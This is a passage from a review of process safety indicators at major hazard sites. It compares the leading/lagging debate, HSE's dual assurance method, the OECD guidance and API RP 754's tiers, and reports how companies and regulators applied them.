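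Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson kept the distinction but disagreed about what it means. Kjellén defines a leading indicator as one that tracks changes in an organisation that could raise or lower its risk. This is much broader than HSE's definition, since it could include a reorganisation or the loss of experienced staff. Dyreborg replied in *The causal relation between lead and lag indicators* (2009), and Mazri lists Dyreborg, Ericson and Hale among those who think the same indicator can be leading in one context and lagging in another. Hudson warned that the relationship between the events leading to an accident and its consequences is complex and non-linear, so a site can't assume that halving its minor incidents will halve its risk of a major one.

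Wreathall was ready to drop the labels, as the title of his reply, "Leading? Lagging? Whatever!", suggests. He traced them to economics, where a leading indicator is supposed to change before the economy turns. Economists largely agree on how to recognise that turning point, which is a change of direction in a series of figures. Safety specialists have no such agreement, because the turning point could be a leak, a weakened control or a change in how the company works.

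Wreathall instead described indicators as stand-ins for whatever a company's model of safety treats as important. *Indicators of safety culture* (Reiman and Pietikainen, 2010) reports his advice to use them as triggers for a closer look, such as a small audit or a staff survey. A site that follows this advice needs to know which figures should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't need to label them leading or lagging. Woods and Zwetsloot also wanted to drop the labels, and Zwetsloot was more interested in whether indicators help an organisation learn.

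Grote suggested starting instead with the purpose of an indicator, and Hale distinguished three purposes: monitoring the level of safety, deciding where and when to act, and motivating people who can act. An indicator that suits one purpose may not suit another. Hudson pointed out, for instance, that most organisations will need figures that vary noticeably each quarter or year to influence managers. A count of overdue repairs might vary enough, whereas a count of major fires does not.

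Kjellén also proposed combining performance data with risk assessment and expert judgement. This would help where events are too rare for counts to be useful, although it relies on experts who may overlook the same risks as the people running the site.

Mearns raised a harder problem for HSE's method, which is how a manager who invests in the activities behind the leading indicators can show that safety has improved as a result. The manager would still need evidence that the activity affects the outcome, even if "leading" were better defined or the word were dropped.

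### Hopkins's rejoinder

In *Reply to comments* (2009), according to Mazri, Hopkins sorted the competing views into two groups. In the "relativist" view, which is HSE's, whether an indicator is leading or lagging depends on the control the site is measuring. In the "absolutist" view, an indicator is leading if it measures something before a fixed event, usually a loss of containment, and lagging if it measures something after that event.

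If a high-level alarm fails but nothing escapes, the relativist counts the failure as a lagging indicator and the absolutist counts it as a leading one, but both should investigate it the same way.

Hopkins argued that neither view is consistent in practice. Relativists sometimes classify the same indicator differently according to circumstances, and absolutists can't agree on where the boundary lies. His criticism of the absolutist view matters less for dual assurance, because a site using HSE's method doesn't need a single boundary for the whole plant. It only has to decide what counts as success for each control.

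### HSE's later position

Travers, giving the regulator's view in the same testimony, acknowledged that the terms confuse people. He said many organisations treat an accident without serious consequences, such as a release of flammable liquid that doesn't ignite, as a leading indicator. He regards such an accident as a failure to control the risk.

He kept both labels, but said that an indicator's most important feature is the information it provides about "the status of an essential control measure". The action people take in response matters most. This is close to Hopkins's conclusion that indicators should measure how well the controls work.

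Travers and Hopkins differ over which evidence to prefer. Travers says leading indicators offer a much greater opportunity for prevention, while learning from lagging ones comes "after the event" and so, in one sense, too late. Hopkins prefers data on failures in use where there are enough of them. HSE's definition of lagging indicators weakens Travers's point because it includes failures that occur before any harm. But Travers is right about controls that rarely have to act, because a site may get no second chance after they fail.

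### The debate since 2009

Later researchers have mostly added new meanings instead of settling on one. In their report for Sweden's nuclear safety regulator, Reiman and Pietikainen divide indicators into three groups:

- drive indicators, which measure work in areas that managers have chosen to improve;
- monitor indicators, which track current activities, skills, motivation and how well control measures work;
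- feedback indicators, which measure outcomes.

One classification treats drive and monitor indicators as leading and feedback indicators as lagging. Alarm failures found in tests seem to be monitor indicators, because they show how well a control works. That would make them leading, whereas HSE's input and outcome rule makes them lagging.

Reiman and Pietikainen also want organisations to say what they think safety is before they choose an indicator. For example, a nuclear plant could have few unplanned emergency shutdowns because its shutdown system failed to act when it should have, so a low number may not mean that the plant is safer, though people often assume it does.

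Payne (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, used a large sample of chemical workers to study the relationship between incidents and process safety climate, meaning workers' shared impressions of how seriously their employer takes process safety. The study examined this relationship in both directions. Both are plausible, since a poor climate could lead to incidents and an incident could change what workers think of their employer. Similarly, a serious leak might prompt managers to order more inspections. The order of two events therefore doesn't settle which indicator is leading.

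In *A systems approach*, Leveson, a member of the Baker panel, instead bases leading indicators on the assumptions that a system's safety depends on. At Buncefield, one such assumption was that the switch's lever stayed in its operating position after a test. Leveson's model of accidents includes more than failed components and chains of events.

Delatour and colleagues compared seven industry guidelines available by 2014, including HSE's, and found that the meaning of "leading and lagging" varied among them, although all seven were meant to help organisations manage safety. They cite Øien, who thought the argument resembled an older one about direct and indirect indicators and blamed the repetition on ignorance of research from the 1980s and 1990s.

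Even the term "process safety indicator" has no agreed meaning. Mazri counts more than 15 definitions in *Process safety indicators, a review of literature* (Swuste, Theunissen and colleagues, 2016). Simple explanations for practitioners don't help much either. In Safety+Health's *The measure of safety*, lagging indicators measure past events and leading indicators measure current ones. Taken literally, that definition would turn last month's completed alarm tests into a lagging indicator.

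Swuste, van Nunen and colleagues (2019) report in *Process safety indicators, how solid is the concept?* that people still treat occupational accident rates as a sign of process safety, which is a more basic mistake. Companies that do this would gain more from measuring process hazards than from refining their definition of "leading".

#### Mazri's case against the classification

Mazri goes further than Hopkins and argues that the distinction fails as a scientific classification. Such a classification needs categories that contain similar items, differ clearly from each other, and together cover the whole subject. Leading and lagging indicators don't meet these standards, because people draw the boundary in different places and the same figure can count as either. Mazri also adds a "holistic" view to the relativist and absolutist ones. In this view, which includes Kjellén's definition, a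 leading indicator is anything that anticipates a change in how vulnerable the system is.

The label can also depend on who is using the figure. The number of alarms that fail their tests shows a maintenance manager the result of the department's work, but it gives an early warning to an operations manager whose staff rely on those alarms. Mazri therefore wants a classification that takes account of how people calculate and use an indicator and what they believe about safety.

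But Mazri also gives one of the better defences of HSE's method. If the leading indicator is the amount of training and the lagging one is the number of major fires, a long chain of events lies between them, and many other things could explain a change in the number of fires. HSE instead compares the upkeep of one control with the performance of that same control. These are closely enough linked that people at the site can work out how upkeep should affect performance and check whether it does.

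Mazri sees two drawbacks in this approach. The first is that it doesn't consider how different controls interact, as the gauge and the switch did at Buncefield. The second, according to Mazri, is that HSE abandoned event counts as lagging indicators. This overstates the change, because HSE's storage site example still counts losses of containment and failed product transfers, although it links each count to a particular control.

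### What a useful pair needs

If the labels "leading" and "lagging" are unreliable, a site could drop them and ask for two independent sources of evidence about each control. Two sources are independent if one mistake is unlikely to spoil both. Applying this test to alarms shows that different pairs of sources provide evidence on different questions.

| Pair | What it can show | What it can miss |
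|---|---|---|
| Tests done (A) and failures in tests (B) | Whether staff test the alarms and whether the alarms pass | Faults that the test can't detect |
| Tests done (A) and failures in use (C) | Whether testing keeps the alarms working when operators need them | Faults in alarms that nobody has needed yet |
| Failures in tests (B) and failures in use (C) | Whether the test finds the faults that matter | Whether staff are skipping tests |

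Tests completed and failures found during them form a leading and lagging pair under the input and outcome rule. But both come from the same testing programme, so a bad test can make both look good, as probably happened with the replacement switch at Buncefield.

Failures in tests and failures in use would both be lagging indicators under the same rule, so a site that insisted on one leading and one lagging indicator would reject the pair. Yet comparing them is a good way to find a bad test. Suppose 2% of alarms fail their tests, but operators need an alarm 20 times in a year and it fails four times. If the true failure rate were 2% and the failures were independent, four or more would happen by chance less than once in a thousand such years, which is a reason to suspect that the test is missing something.

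Independent evidence is not enough by itself, however. Managers who have only the two failure rates can see that the alarms are unreliable, but not whether technicians have neglected the testing. They also need a measure of the testing to decide whether to get people to do it properly or to change it. HSE's method therefore requires a distinction between what people do to maintain a control and how well the control performs, but it doesn't require an agreed meaning for "leading" and "lagging".

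A site could split HSE's lagging count for alarms into failures in tests and failures in use. This would give it all three types and still keep the limit on the number of indicators. The site should also record the number of tests and the number of demands, so that managers can compare the two failure rates.

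## How does the method differ from the OECD guidance and API RP 754?

A site that follows HSE's guide chooses its own indicators, so outsiders can't easily compare its figures with another site's. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) kept HSE's approach and added a long list of indicators to choose from. The American Petroleum Institute (API) instead defined certain events precisely so that refineries and petrochemical plants would all count the same things.

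### The OECD guidance

HSE and the OECD borrowed from each other. An OECD expert group published an interim guide in 2003, which HSE took into account when it wrote HSG254. The OECD then revised its guide with a new expert group that included Travers of HSE. The procedure in the OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators* (2008) is based on HSE's.

The guidance is voluntary and has a wider audience than HSE's. It is for any enterprise that could have a chemical accident, including paper mills, food refrigeration plants and small firms that store chlorine. It has seven steps:

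1. Establish the team.
2. Identify the key issues of concern.
3. Define outcome indicators and how to measure them.
4. Define activities indicators and how to measure them.
5. Collect the data and report the results.
6. Act on the findings.
7. Evaluate and refine the indicators.

The first five steps closely match HSE's. The main change is that acting on the findings becomes a step of its own.

In the OECD guidance, an outcome indicator shows whether a safety policy, procedure or practice is achieving its desired result. An activities indicator shows whether people are taking the actions the enterprise believes are necessary. The OECD describes them as similar to lagging and leading indicators, respectively. The OECD's names are clearer because they describe what each indicator measures and don't suggest that one comes before the other.

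In one of the OECD's fictional examples, a chemical manufacturer that has had several incidents after changes to its plant uses outcome and activities indicators together. Its outcome indicator is the number of incidents caused by poor management of change, divided by the number of changes made. Its activities indicators are the share of people requesting changes who have had training, the number of times they have to resubmit a request, and the number of requests each reviewer handles.

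After a year, everyone has had the training and people resubmit fewer requests, but there are still too many incidents and the number of requests per reviewer hasn't fallen. The team discovers that a reviewer retired and nobody replaced him, which cancelled out the time saved by better requests. The plant manager assigns another engineer to review requests.

The manufacturer divides by the number of changes so that a year with many changes doesn't look badly managed. The OECD calls this indexing and gives much more advice than HSE on how to turn data into a useful figure. The storage site in HSE's example could index its failed product transfers in the same way.

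#### When the indicators disagree

The OECD and HSE give different advice for cases where the activities indicator is good but the outcome is poor. The OECD tells the team to check whether the activities indicator has the right focus. HSE concludes that the control is ineffective, provided the indicators are closely linked. HSE's reading fits the Buncefield gauge better, because the gauge kept sticking after staff freed it, and redefining the indicator alone would not have fixed it.

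The OECD's advice is better in the opposite case, where the activities indicator is poor but the outcome is good. HSE thinks the site is probably measuring in the wrong place. The OECD adds that the poor performance may be real but not yet have caused an unwanted outcome.

#### The menu

The menu covers 27 topics in six groups: general management, procedures, technical issues, cooperation with outsiders, emergency preparedness, and accident reporting and investigation. Each topic has a target, much like HSE's desired safety outcome, followed by possible outcome and activities indicators. The OECD says the menu isn't a checklist and suggests that an enterprise cover perhaps a dozen subjects at most. It also warns teams against asking what they can measure before deciding what they should measure.

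The menu is useful for finding neglected topics, but many of its activities indicators are weaker than HSE's leading indicators because they often record only whether something exists. One maintenance indicator, for example, is whether there is a system for testing safety systems, including overfill protection. The operator at Buncefield could have answered yes until the day of the explosion. The OECD warns elsewhere that a yes-or-no measure may not show change, so a team should turn such questions into figures, such as the share of tests done on time.

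The menu also departs from the OECD's own definitions by listing the amount of safety device testing done, compared with the amount planned, as an outcome indicator. Testing is an activity, and HSE classes the same measure as leading in its storage example.

### API RP 754 and its four tiers

API first published Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) in April 2010, in response to a recommendation the CSB made after Texas City. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) had published its own metrics in December 2007, whose definitions became the basis of the standard. CCPS has since revised its metrics to match. The figures below come from CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), which follows the standard's second edition.

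RP 754 sorts indicators into a pyramid, with the most serious events at the top.

| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | A large release; a release that kills someone | Public reporting and comparison |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | A smaller release; a release that causes a minor injury | Public reporting and comparison |
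| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens; a process leaves its safe limits; a safety device fails a test | Inside the company |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the management system | Training completed on schedule; actions closed on time | Inside the company |

#### How an event reaches Tier 1 or Tier 2

The process must be directly involved, so a fire in an office doesn't count. The event then needs to meet only one of the criteria for a tier. These are the main ones:

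| Consequence | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a worker | Death, or an injury that causes days away from work | Any other recordable injury |
| Injury to a member of the public | Death or admission to hospital | None |
| Effect on the community | Officials order people to evacuate or shelter | None |
| Direct cost of a fire or explosion | $100,000 or more | $2,500 up to $100,000 |
| Release of flammable gas | 500 kg or more | 50 kg up to 500 kg |
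| Release of petrol | 1,000 kg or more | 100 kg up to 1,000 kg |
| Release of a gas in the most toxic class | 5 kg or more | 0.5 kg up to 5 kg |

The quantities apply to outdoor releases within any one hour. In one of CCPS's examples, a leak of ten barrels of petrol from a pipe is in Tier 1 if it all escapes within an hour. If the same amount leaks steadily over two weeks, it is in neither Tier 1 nor Tier 2, though the company may count it in Tier 3.

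API RP 754 counts a loss of primary containment, meaning a release from the tank, pipe or other equipment that should hold the material. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) classes the bund around a tank as secondary containment, so a spill counts even if the bund catches all of it. In a CCPS example, a faulty gauge lets about 7,000 kg of flammable liquid overflow into the bund, and the event is still Tier 1.

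#### What the company decides

Companies choose their own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators because these are too site-specific for outsiders to compare. CCPS strongly recommends using all four tiers, but admits that no clear line separates Tiers 3 and 4. It also advises companies to trace near misses to the weak part of the management system. This resembles HSE's pairing, but a company can still choose unrelated indicators for the two tiers, such as relief valve openings in Tier 3 and attendance at permit-to-work training in Tier 4.

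#### Rates and severity

To compare sites of different sizes, companies divide the number of events by the hours people worked:

Tier 1 rate = (number of Tier 1 events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

The rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with 1,000 workers, each working 2,000 hours a year, and five Tier 1 events would have a rate of 0.5. A fuel depot with 40 workers on the same hours and one event would have a rate of 2.5, five times as high. One more event would double the depot's rate and one fewer would reduce it to zero, so its rate for a single year is a poor measure of how well it is run.

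Hours worked are a sensible basis for injury rates, because more hours expose more people to injury, but they are less suitable for leaks. If a site automates some of its work and its hours fall by a fifth, its leak rate rises by a quarter even though its pipes and number of leaks are the same. The amount a site produces may be a better basis. Hopkins notes in *Safety Indicators for Offshore Drilling* that Australia's offshore regulator divides gas releases by the volume of production.

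Companies also calculate a severity rate. They score each Tier 1 event for harm to people, fire damage, the size of the release, disruption to the community and damage to the environment. Each category that applies adds 1, 3, 9 or 27 points, so the maximum is 135. A worker's death adds nine points and several deaths add 27.

#### The current edition

API (2026) announced the fourth edition on 6 August 2026.

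| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| First, 2010 | Introduced the four tiers |
| Second, 2016 | Revised the Tier 1 and Tier 2 thresholds; added optional severity scores |
| Third, 2021 | Made severity scores mandatory; added another way to classify chemicals |
| Fourth, 2026 | Adjusted the cost thresholds for inflation; revised the assessment of fires, explosions and releases that don't ignite; clarified definitions; expanded the data companies record |

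The third edition's new classification uses the Globally Harmonized System, the international scheme for labelling chemicals, according to API's account in CSB's *Status Change Summary*. Companies previously relied on toxic inhalation categories and the American and United Nations rules for transporting dangerous goods, according to the conference abstract *How to Apply Ghs for Classifying Process Safety Events*.

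Each revision of API RP 754 makes trends harder to read. If the cost thresholds rise, some fires that would have been Tier 1 events become Tier 2 events, and the Tier 1 count falls without any site becoming safer. Companies that compare years across editions should reclassify their old events under the new rules.

### The three schemes compared

| | HSE's guide | OECD guidance | API RP 754 |
|---|---|---|---|
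| Purpose | To assure managers that critical controls are working | To help any enterprise with hazardous chemicals set up its own programme | To track performance and compare companies, as well as to improve individual sites |
| What each indicator is about | A risk control system | A policy, procedure or practice | An event in Tiers 1 and 2; a safety system or management activity in Tiers 3 and 4 |
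| Who chooses | The site or company | The enterprise, with help from the menu | API's committee for Tiers 1 and 2; the company for Tiers 3 and 4 |
| Comparison between companies | Poor, unless they agree on common indicators | Poor, for the same reason | Good for definitions in Tiers 1 and 2; poor in Tiers 3 and 4 |
| Public reporting | Not part of the method | Optional; the menu covers communication with the public | Tiers 1 and 2 are designed for it |

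In its summary of the third edition of *Recommended Practice 754*, API describes Tiers 1 and 2 as suitable for nationwide public reporting. CCPS goes further and recommends that companies publish their counts, rates and severity rates.

RP 754 provides information that is good for comparison but of limited help to the person who has to repair the plant. A Tier 1 count shows that large releases are happening, but not which control failed. HSE's paired indicators point to the failed control.

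### One petrol spill under each scheme

Suppose a storage tank at a fuel terminal overflows during a delivery. Within 20 minutes, 300 kg of petrol (about 400 litres) spills into the bund. It doesn't ignite, and nobody is hurt or has to leave. Investigators find that the gauge stuck because of poor maintenance and that the high-level alarm did not sound.

**Under HSE's method, the spill is a lagging event.** Using the indicators from HSE's storage example, the site would count one gauge failure and one alarm failure under instrumentation and alarms, and one loss of containment under inspection and maintenance. The counts would be the same whatever the size of the spill. Managers would then check the leading indicators for both systems to see whether technicians had done the tests and repairs on time.

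**Under the OECD guidance, the spill is an outcome event, but the site must choose the right indicator to record it.** The guidance's maintenance topic includes the number of incidents caused by inferior maintenance, which would cover this spill. The storage topic's target is to avoid any loss of containment, but none of its suggested outcome indicators counts spills. One measures how many tanks have overfill protection, which the accident would not change.

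**Under RP 754, the spill is a Tier 2 event,** because 300 kg lies between the two petrol thresholds. The failed alarm doesn't affect the tier. Small changes to the story do:

| What happens instead | Classification |
|---|---|
| 80 kg spills | Tier 3, if the company counts smaller releases |
| 300 kg spills evenly over four hours | Tier 3, on the same condition, because only 75 kg escapes in any hour |
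| 1,200 kg spills within an hour | Tier 1 |
| 300 kg spills and injures an operator, who misses the next day's work | Tier 1 |
| An automatic valve stops the flow before anything spills | Tier 3, if the company counts demands on its safety systems |

These classifications use the second edition's thresholds. A company reporting now would need to check them against the fourth edition, which changed how companies assess releases that don't ignite.

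#### Is the spill a leading indicator?

CCPS says that Tier 2 events act as a leading indicator for Tier 1 because they may be precursors of something worse. HSE objects that a Tier 2 release is already a failure to control the risk, a point Travers made to the CSB. At the terminal, both the gauge and the alarm had failed.

HSE's objection matters if the label affects what managers do. A manager who hears the spill called a "leading indicator" may treat it as a sign of possible trouble ahead and not ask why two safeguards failed. CCPS doesn't recommend that response. It says the investigation of a near miss should reflect what could have happened as well as what did.

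CCPS also makes a claim about prediction, which can be true even if HSE is right about the individual spill. A company with frequent small spills may well be more likely to have a large one, but it would need to compare similar spills over time to find out.

### Why release counts don't work for drilling

RP 754 was first published in the same month as the blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, which the rig Deepwater Horizon was drilling. A blowout is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas from a well. BP adopted API's definitions in 2010 and concentrated on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events. In a working paper for the CSB's inquiry, Hopkins argues that counting these events is useful at a refinery but gives little information about the risk of a blowout.

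Most releases on a drilling rig have nothing to do with blowouts. Some wells routinely give off gas during drilling, especially in shale, and rigs normally vent it to the air. A worker on the Deepwater Horizon said gas alerts were so frequent that he stopped hearing them. This gas can be dangerous, but it isn't a sign that the crew is losing control of the well, and nobody could realistically estimate its weight to compare it with a threshold. Oil spills are no better a guide, since they tend to come from burst hydraulic hoses. A company could therefore reduce both kinds of release without making a blowout less likely.

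Blowouts themselves are too rare to count. A study for the American offshore regulator found 39 in the Gulf between 1992 and 2006, or two to three a year across the whole region. Hopkins proposes four other indicators for the regulator to require:

- **The number of kicks.** A kick is an unwanted flow of fluid from the rock into the well, and it is the immediate precursor of a blowout. Kicks are much more common than blowouts.
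- **The time crews take to respond to a kick.** At Macondo they took about 40 minutes to recognise the last one, which was too late. A little over a month earlier, another kick on the same rig had gone unnoticed for 33 minutes.
- **The number of cement failures.** Cement is meant to seal the well. Its failure began 18 of the 39 blowouts, as well as the one at Macondo.
- **The number of gas alarms.** This would measure how often vented gas reaches a dangerous concentration, which is a separate hazard from a blowout.

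Hopkins also thinks companies would find it harder to manipulate the number of kicks than the size of a release. Engineers have to estimate a release from the pressure, the duration and the size of the hole, and they could favour a lower figure. A kick is fairly unambiguous, and instruments record the data needed to calculate the response time.

One objection is that difficult wells have more kicks, so a simple count would penalise companies that drill them. Hopkins suggests adjusting for this with an index that sorts wells into five levels of complexity. The count should also allow for the number of wells a company drills.

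Response time suits HSE's method particularly well. BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, simulated kicks without warning, perhaps weekly, and timed the crew's response. One rig may have too few real kicks for a useful average, but it can simulate as many as it needs. Comparing response times in simulated and real kicks would also show whether the simulations were realistic.

After Macondo, BP began tracking kicks, overdue repairs to safety-critical equipment and approved departures from its engineering rules. Norway and Australia already required companies to report all kicks, but the United States did not. API has since added an annex to RP 754 that adapts the standard's scope and its definition of a process to drilling and production. This wider scope doesn't answer Hopkins's criticism if companies still count releases and ignore kicks.

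### Using a common standard with tailored pairs

A company can use RP 754 to compare its sites and HSE's method to choose what goes into Tiers 3 and 4. It should start with a control, not with a tier. For overfill protection on petrol tanks, the indicators could be:

| Indicator | Tier | HSE's term |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests and repairs completed on schedule | 4 | Leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | 3 | Lagging |
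| Times a tank rises above its safe limit | 3 | Lagging, for the filling system |
| Times the automatic shut-off has to act, and times it fails | 3 | Failures are lagging; demands show how often it was needed |
| Overfills that spill 100 kg up to 1,000 kg | 2 | Lagging |
| Overfills that spill 1,000 kg or more | 1 | Lagging |

All six rows concern the same accident, so managers can follow a problem from one tier to another. If tank levels are exceeding their limits more often but nothing has spilled, the shut-off is preventing spills and the filling system needs attention. If the shut-off is also failing its tests, the site should stop relying on it until it is repaired.

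The site needs only one record for each event, covering the material, quantity, duration, any harm and every control that failed. Staff can work out the tier from the quantity and harm, and use the list of failed controls to update the pairs of indicators. They should record failed controls even when the release is too small for Tier 2, because a small spill can reveal the same broken alarm as a large one.

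Different people need different parts of the data. Travers says indicators should first serve the people who do the hazardous work, because they can act on them immediately, then managers and directors, and then outsiders such as governments and the public. The operators at the terminal need to know today that the alarm on a particular tank has failed. The company's directors need the indicator pairs for the most critical controls at each site, as well as the Tier 1 and Tier 2 rates. The public can use the rates to compare companies.

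Hopkins applies his rule about countable events to the tiers and says managers should focus on Tiers 1 and 2 where there are enough events for a meaningful rate, and on Tiers 3 and 4 where there are too few. A refinery with many releases still needs the paired indicators, because it could halve its leaks from seals and corroded pipes while the overfill switch on a petrol tank remained broken.

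## What went wrong when major hazard sites used the method?

Companies that tried to set process safety indicators often chose too many, or chose ones that had little to do with the controls that prevent accidents. Much of the evidence for this is the opinion of inspectors and safety managers. A trial in the explosives industry, a survey of companies and several rounds of inspections add some figures, but none measured whether indicators made sites safer.

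### What HSE saw companies do

Most companies had little or no experience of setting indicators for major hazards, according to Travers, who led HSE's work on the subject. They tended to overuse indicators in other parts of their business, where they set 50 to 100. A company that set as many for process safety would far exceed the limit in HSE's guide, which is 27 for a site with nine risk control systems.

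Travers also found that companies wanted a ready-made list of indicators for their industry instead of starting with an analysis of their own risks. He thinks such lists tend to fail because they never quite match an organisation's risks. Doing the analysis also teaches people a lot about whether their controls are sound. Whewell (2012), in *Performance Indicators in major hazard industries*, adds that managers often don't take off-the-shelf indicators seriously because they can't see how the figures relate to the company's procedures.

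In his testimony to the CSB, Travers also blames weak leadership and the search for a quick or simple measure of risk. Some organisations rewarded people only for good news, or praised them for getting around problems in ways that could make the plant less safe. Such companies are unlikely to get honest figures from an indicator programme, and Travers says companies often started one without considering this.

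He also found that companies paid too little attention to who would use the results. If nobody has decided who the figures are for, the report may not be useful to either operators or directors.

Travers gives the number of outstanding audit actions as an example of a measure too far from the control. One action might be to repair a shut-off valve and another to update a form, but each adds one to the total. He would prefer companies to measure where the controls that keep dangerous substances contained have been compromised.

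These are the impressions of someone who had dealt with many companies and wanted the method to succeed. Travers doesn't say how many companies had each problem.

### The explosives industry tries the method

HSE commissioned a study of how well the explosives industry understood and applied dual assurance, published as HSE research report RR759, *Application of performance indicators in the explosives sectors*. Participants thought the most important things to measure were operating procedures and employees' attitudes (Sugden, Healey and colleagues, 2009, *Safety Performance Indicators in the Explosives Sector*). Both are critical in an industry that relies heavily on people following procedures, and both can get worse without anyone noticing.

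Four explosives companies, with more than 20 licensed sites between them, joined a pilot group in May 2007. They tried to follow HSE's six steps, along with some guidelines from the nuclear industry. Sugden and colleagues, who worked for HSE and its laboratory, list the problems the companies reported:

- They thought of so many possible indicators that the process became hard to manage.
- Those with several sites struggled to find indicators that were meaningful at all of them.
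- They found it difficult to combine the results for senior managers in a way that was still informative.
- They were unsure what to compare their figures with and when to drop an indicator.

The companies agreed that the work took a lot of time and needed people from across the organisation. They also agreed that competence was an essential control, but none had found a suitable way to measure it.

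The companies also found it difficult to set tolerances, because for most activities they considered anything below 100% unacceptable and usually corrected any shortfall very quickly. A tolerance of zero is reasonable for explosives, but an indicator that is nearly always at 100% gives managers no trend to follow.

The companies' indicators had little in common, which isn't necessarily a fault, because the companies did different kinds of work and the method is supposed to produce indicators that fit each site. But other explosives companies had no obvious model to follow, and HSE's *Safety performance indicators in the explosives sector* gives this as the reason for developing a worked example on the disposal of waste explosives.

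Leading and lagging indicators are easy to mix up. An early version of the example lists the percentage of staff who take the correct action in an emergency as a lagging indicator, whereas HSE's chemical storage example lists almost the same measure as leading.

#### A database of indicators

In July 2011 seven explosives organisations, the Ministry of Defence and HSE formed a group to find out which indicators worked. *A database of Safety Performance Indicators for the Explosives Industry*, by group members Threlfall and Bridgewater, describes the results. The group collected 135 indicators and put 80 of them in its main database. It moved the rest to a reserve list because they were too specific to one organisation, hard to manage, less valuable or too similar to others.

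The group had still not solved the problem of measuring competence. It looked at more than 20 possible measures and found that knowledge and attendance at training were fairly easy to measure, but performance on the job was very difficult. All the members also had trouble with the management of plant changes, for which they relied on audits after the change. Leading indicators generally took more effort than lagging ones because somebody had to do an audit or inspection to get the data.

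The database is meant to help a company find indicators that might suit it. This is close to the shortcut Travers warned against, since a company could choose from the list without asking what accidents it might have. The group tried to reduce this risk by recording each indicator's background, the effort it takes, its problems and whether it influences what managers do. A company that has already worked through its accident scenarios could save a lot of time by using the database for Step 4.

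### What companies chose to measure

CCPS's 2013 *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey* provides the largest set of figures. Of the 43 member companies that replied, 41 used leading indicators, and the number of indicators per company ranged from three to 28. CCPS had more than 150 corporate members at the time, so companies interested in indicators may be overrepresented. The survey also used "leading" more broadly than HSE does, to include demands on safety systems and other near misses.

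| Indicator | Companies using it |
|---|---|
| Audit actions that are overdue or have had an extension | 34 |
| Actions from hazard studies that are overdue or have had an extension | 33 |
| Inspections of safety-critical equipment completed on time | 31 |
| Demands on safety systems | 27 |
| Times the process went outside safe operating limits | 21 |
| Inspections or tests of containment with unacceptable results | 18 |
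| Assessment of competence after training | 17 |
| Time the plant runs with safety-critical equipment in a failed state | 7 |
| Startups after plant changes with no safety problems related to the change | 5 |

The most common measure was a count of audit actions, which Travers had used as his example of a remote measure. Only seven companies tracked how long they ran the plant with safety-critical equipment out of action, which is much closer to what he wanted. Companies probably prefer to count audit actions because they already list them with deadlines.

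The companies thought that following up actions worked. When CCPS asked which measures were most effective, 31 companies replied. CCPS identified three areas from their answers, one of which included audit actions. The answers are opinion, because CCPS did not compare the companies' choices with their accidents or the condition of their equipment. CCPS describes the industry as still "experimenting and discovering".

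A count of overdue actions has some value. If a hazard study recommends a new shut-off valve and nobody fits it for two years, the plant remains at risk. The count would be more useful if the company reported actions on critical controls separately.

Thirty-five companies described obstacles or explained what had worked for them. Their data systems often recorded injuries but could not easily produce process safety figures, and different sites interpreted the same definition differently. Staff who knew how to extract the data changed jobs or retired. Having too many measures overloaded executives. A few companies said some sites had a history of disciplining people, which may have discouraged staff from reporting problems.

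Of the 28 companies that answered the question, 22 had not dropped any indicators. The others had dropped measures such as the number of audit findings, the number of plant changes completed and the average time taken to investigate an incident. These figures are hard to interpret. More audit findings could mean that the plant is getting worse or that the auditors are getting better, and a faster investigation may be less thorough.

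### What inspectors found

Whewell reports that HSE's review of how offshore companies maintained their installations found most of them were overloaded with information and could not be sure it was accurate. Maintenance systems produced far more detail than senior managers could use. Companies also often collected data that their boards did not use to make decisions, which made people at the plants cynical about collecting it.

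HSE reviewed offshore performance standards again in 2010 as part of a project on corrosion. Whewell reports, without giving a figure, that a significant proportion of the installations either lacked measurable performance standards for some equipment or did not use effective indicators.

By then the industry had begun to share a few common indicators. Besides oil and gas leaks, companies reported their backlog of safety-critical maintenance and the overdue findings of independent checks on safety-critical equipment. Collection began in 2008, and most of the offshore industry was taking part by 2009. Before that, HSE's inspectors had tried to compare maintenance backlogs but could not always do so, because companies calculated them differently. Whewell believes sharing the figures helped the poorest performers learn from the better ones. He also wants each company to develop indicators for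 its own risks.

#### Inspections of COMAH sites

In 2021 the COMAH Competent Authority began inspecting how senior managers led their companies on major hazards. *Competent Authority's Messages to Industry* (Cockton, Walker and Nicholas) includes an HSE inspector's summary of the first year's results. One of the main gaps was that leaders had no assurance about major hazards because of "insufficient use of, or inadequate KPIs" (key performance indicators). Another was that senior leaders were not getting bad news from front-line and technical staff.

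The same summary criticises companies for failing to monitor audit actions that were overdue or had nobody assigned to them. This is compatible with Travers's objection. A company should make sure its audit actions get done, but it shouldn't treat the number outstanding as a measure of how well its controls work.

A joint body of regulators, companies and unions later reported on the first 19 inspections in COMAH Strategic Forum's *Process Safety Leadership*. Inspectors looked at how the company monitored its major hazard performance in 13 of them. The ratings, which the forum gives as percentages, would fit 14 operators:

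| Rating for leadership | Share | Number, if there were 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong assurance | 7% | 1 |
| Good assurance | 29% | 4 |
| Some assurance | 36% | 5 |
| Limited assurance | 21% | 3 |
| Poor assurance | 7% | 1 |
| No assurance | 0% | 0 |

The regulators served three improvement notices on the operator with the poor rating. One was for lacking a comprehensive system to continuously identify, reduce and manage major hazards. Inspectors made recommendations at every company, even the one with the top rating, and these covered indicators among other subjects. The COMAH Strategic Forum advises leaders to understand the indicators, challenge the figures and refresh the set to avoid complacency.

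The ratings are for leadership as a whole, so they don't show how many operators had poor indicators. The sample also isn't typical of COMAH sites. Cockton and colleagues say HSE chose sites for reasons such as poor performance, a high incident rate, a corporate takeover or worrying findings from earlier inspections. The results show that weak indicators occur at sites with known problems, but not how common they are elsewhere or whether they caused the problems.

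#### Thirteen offshore operators

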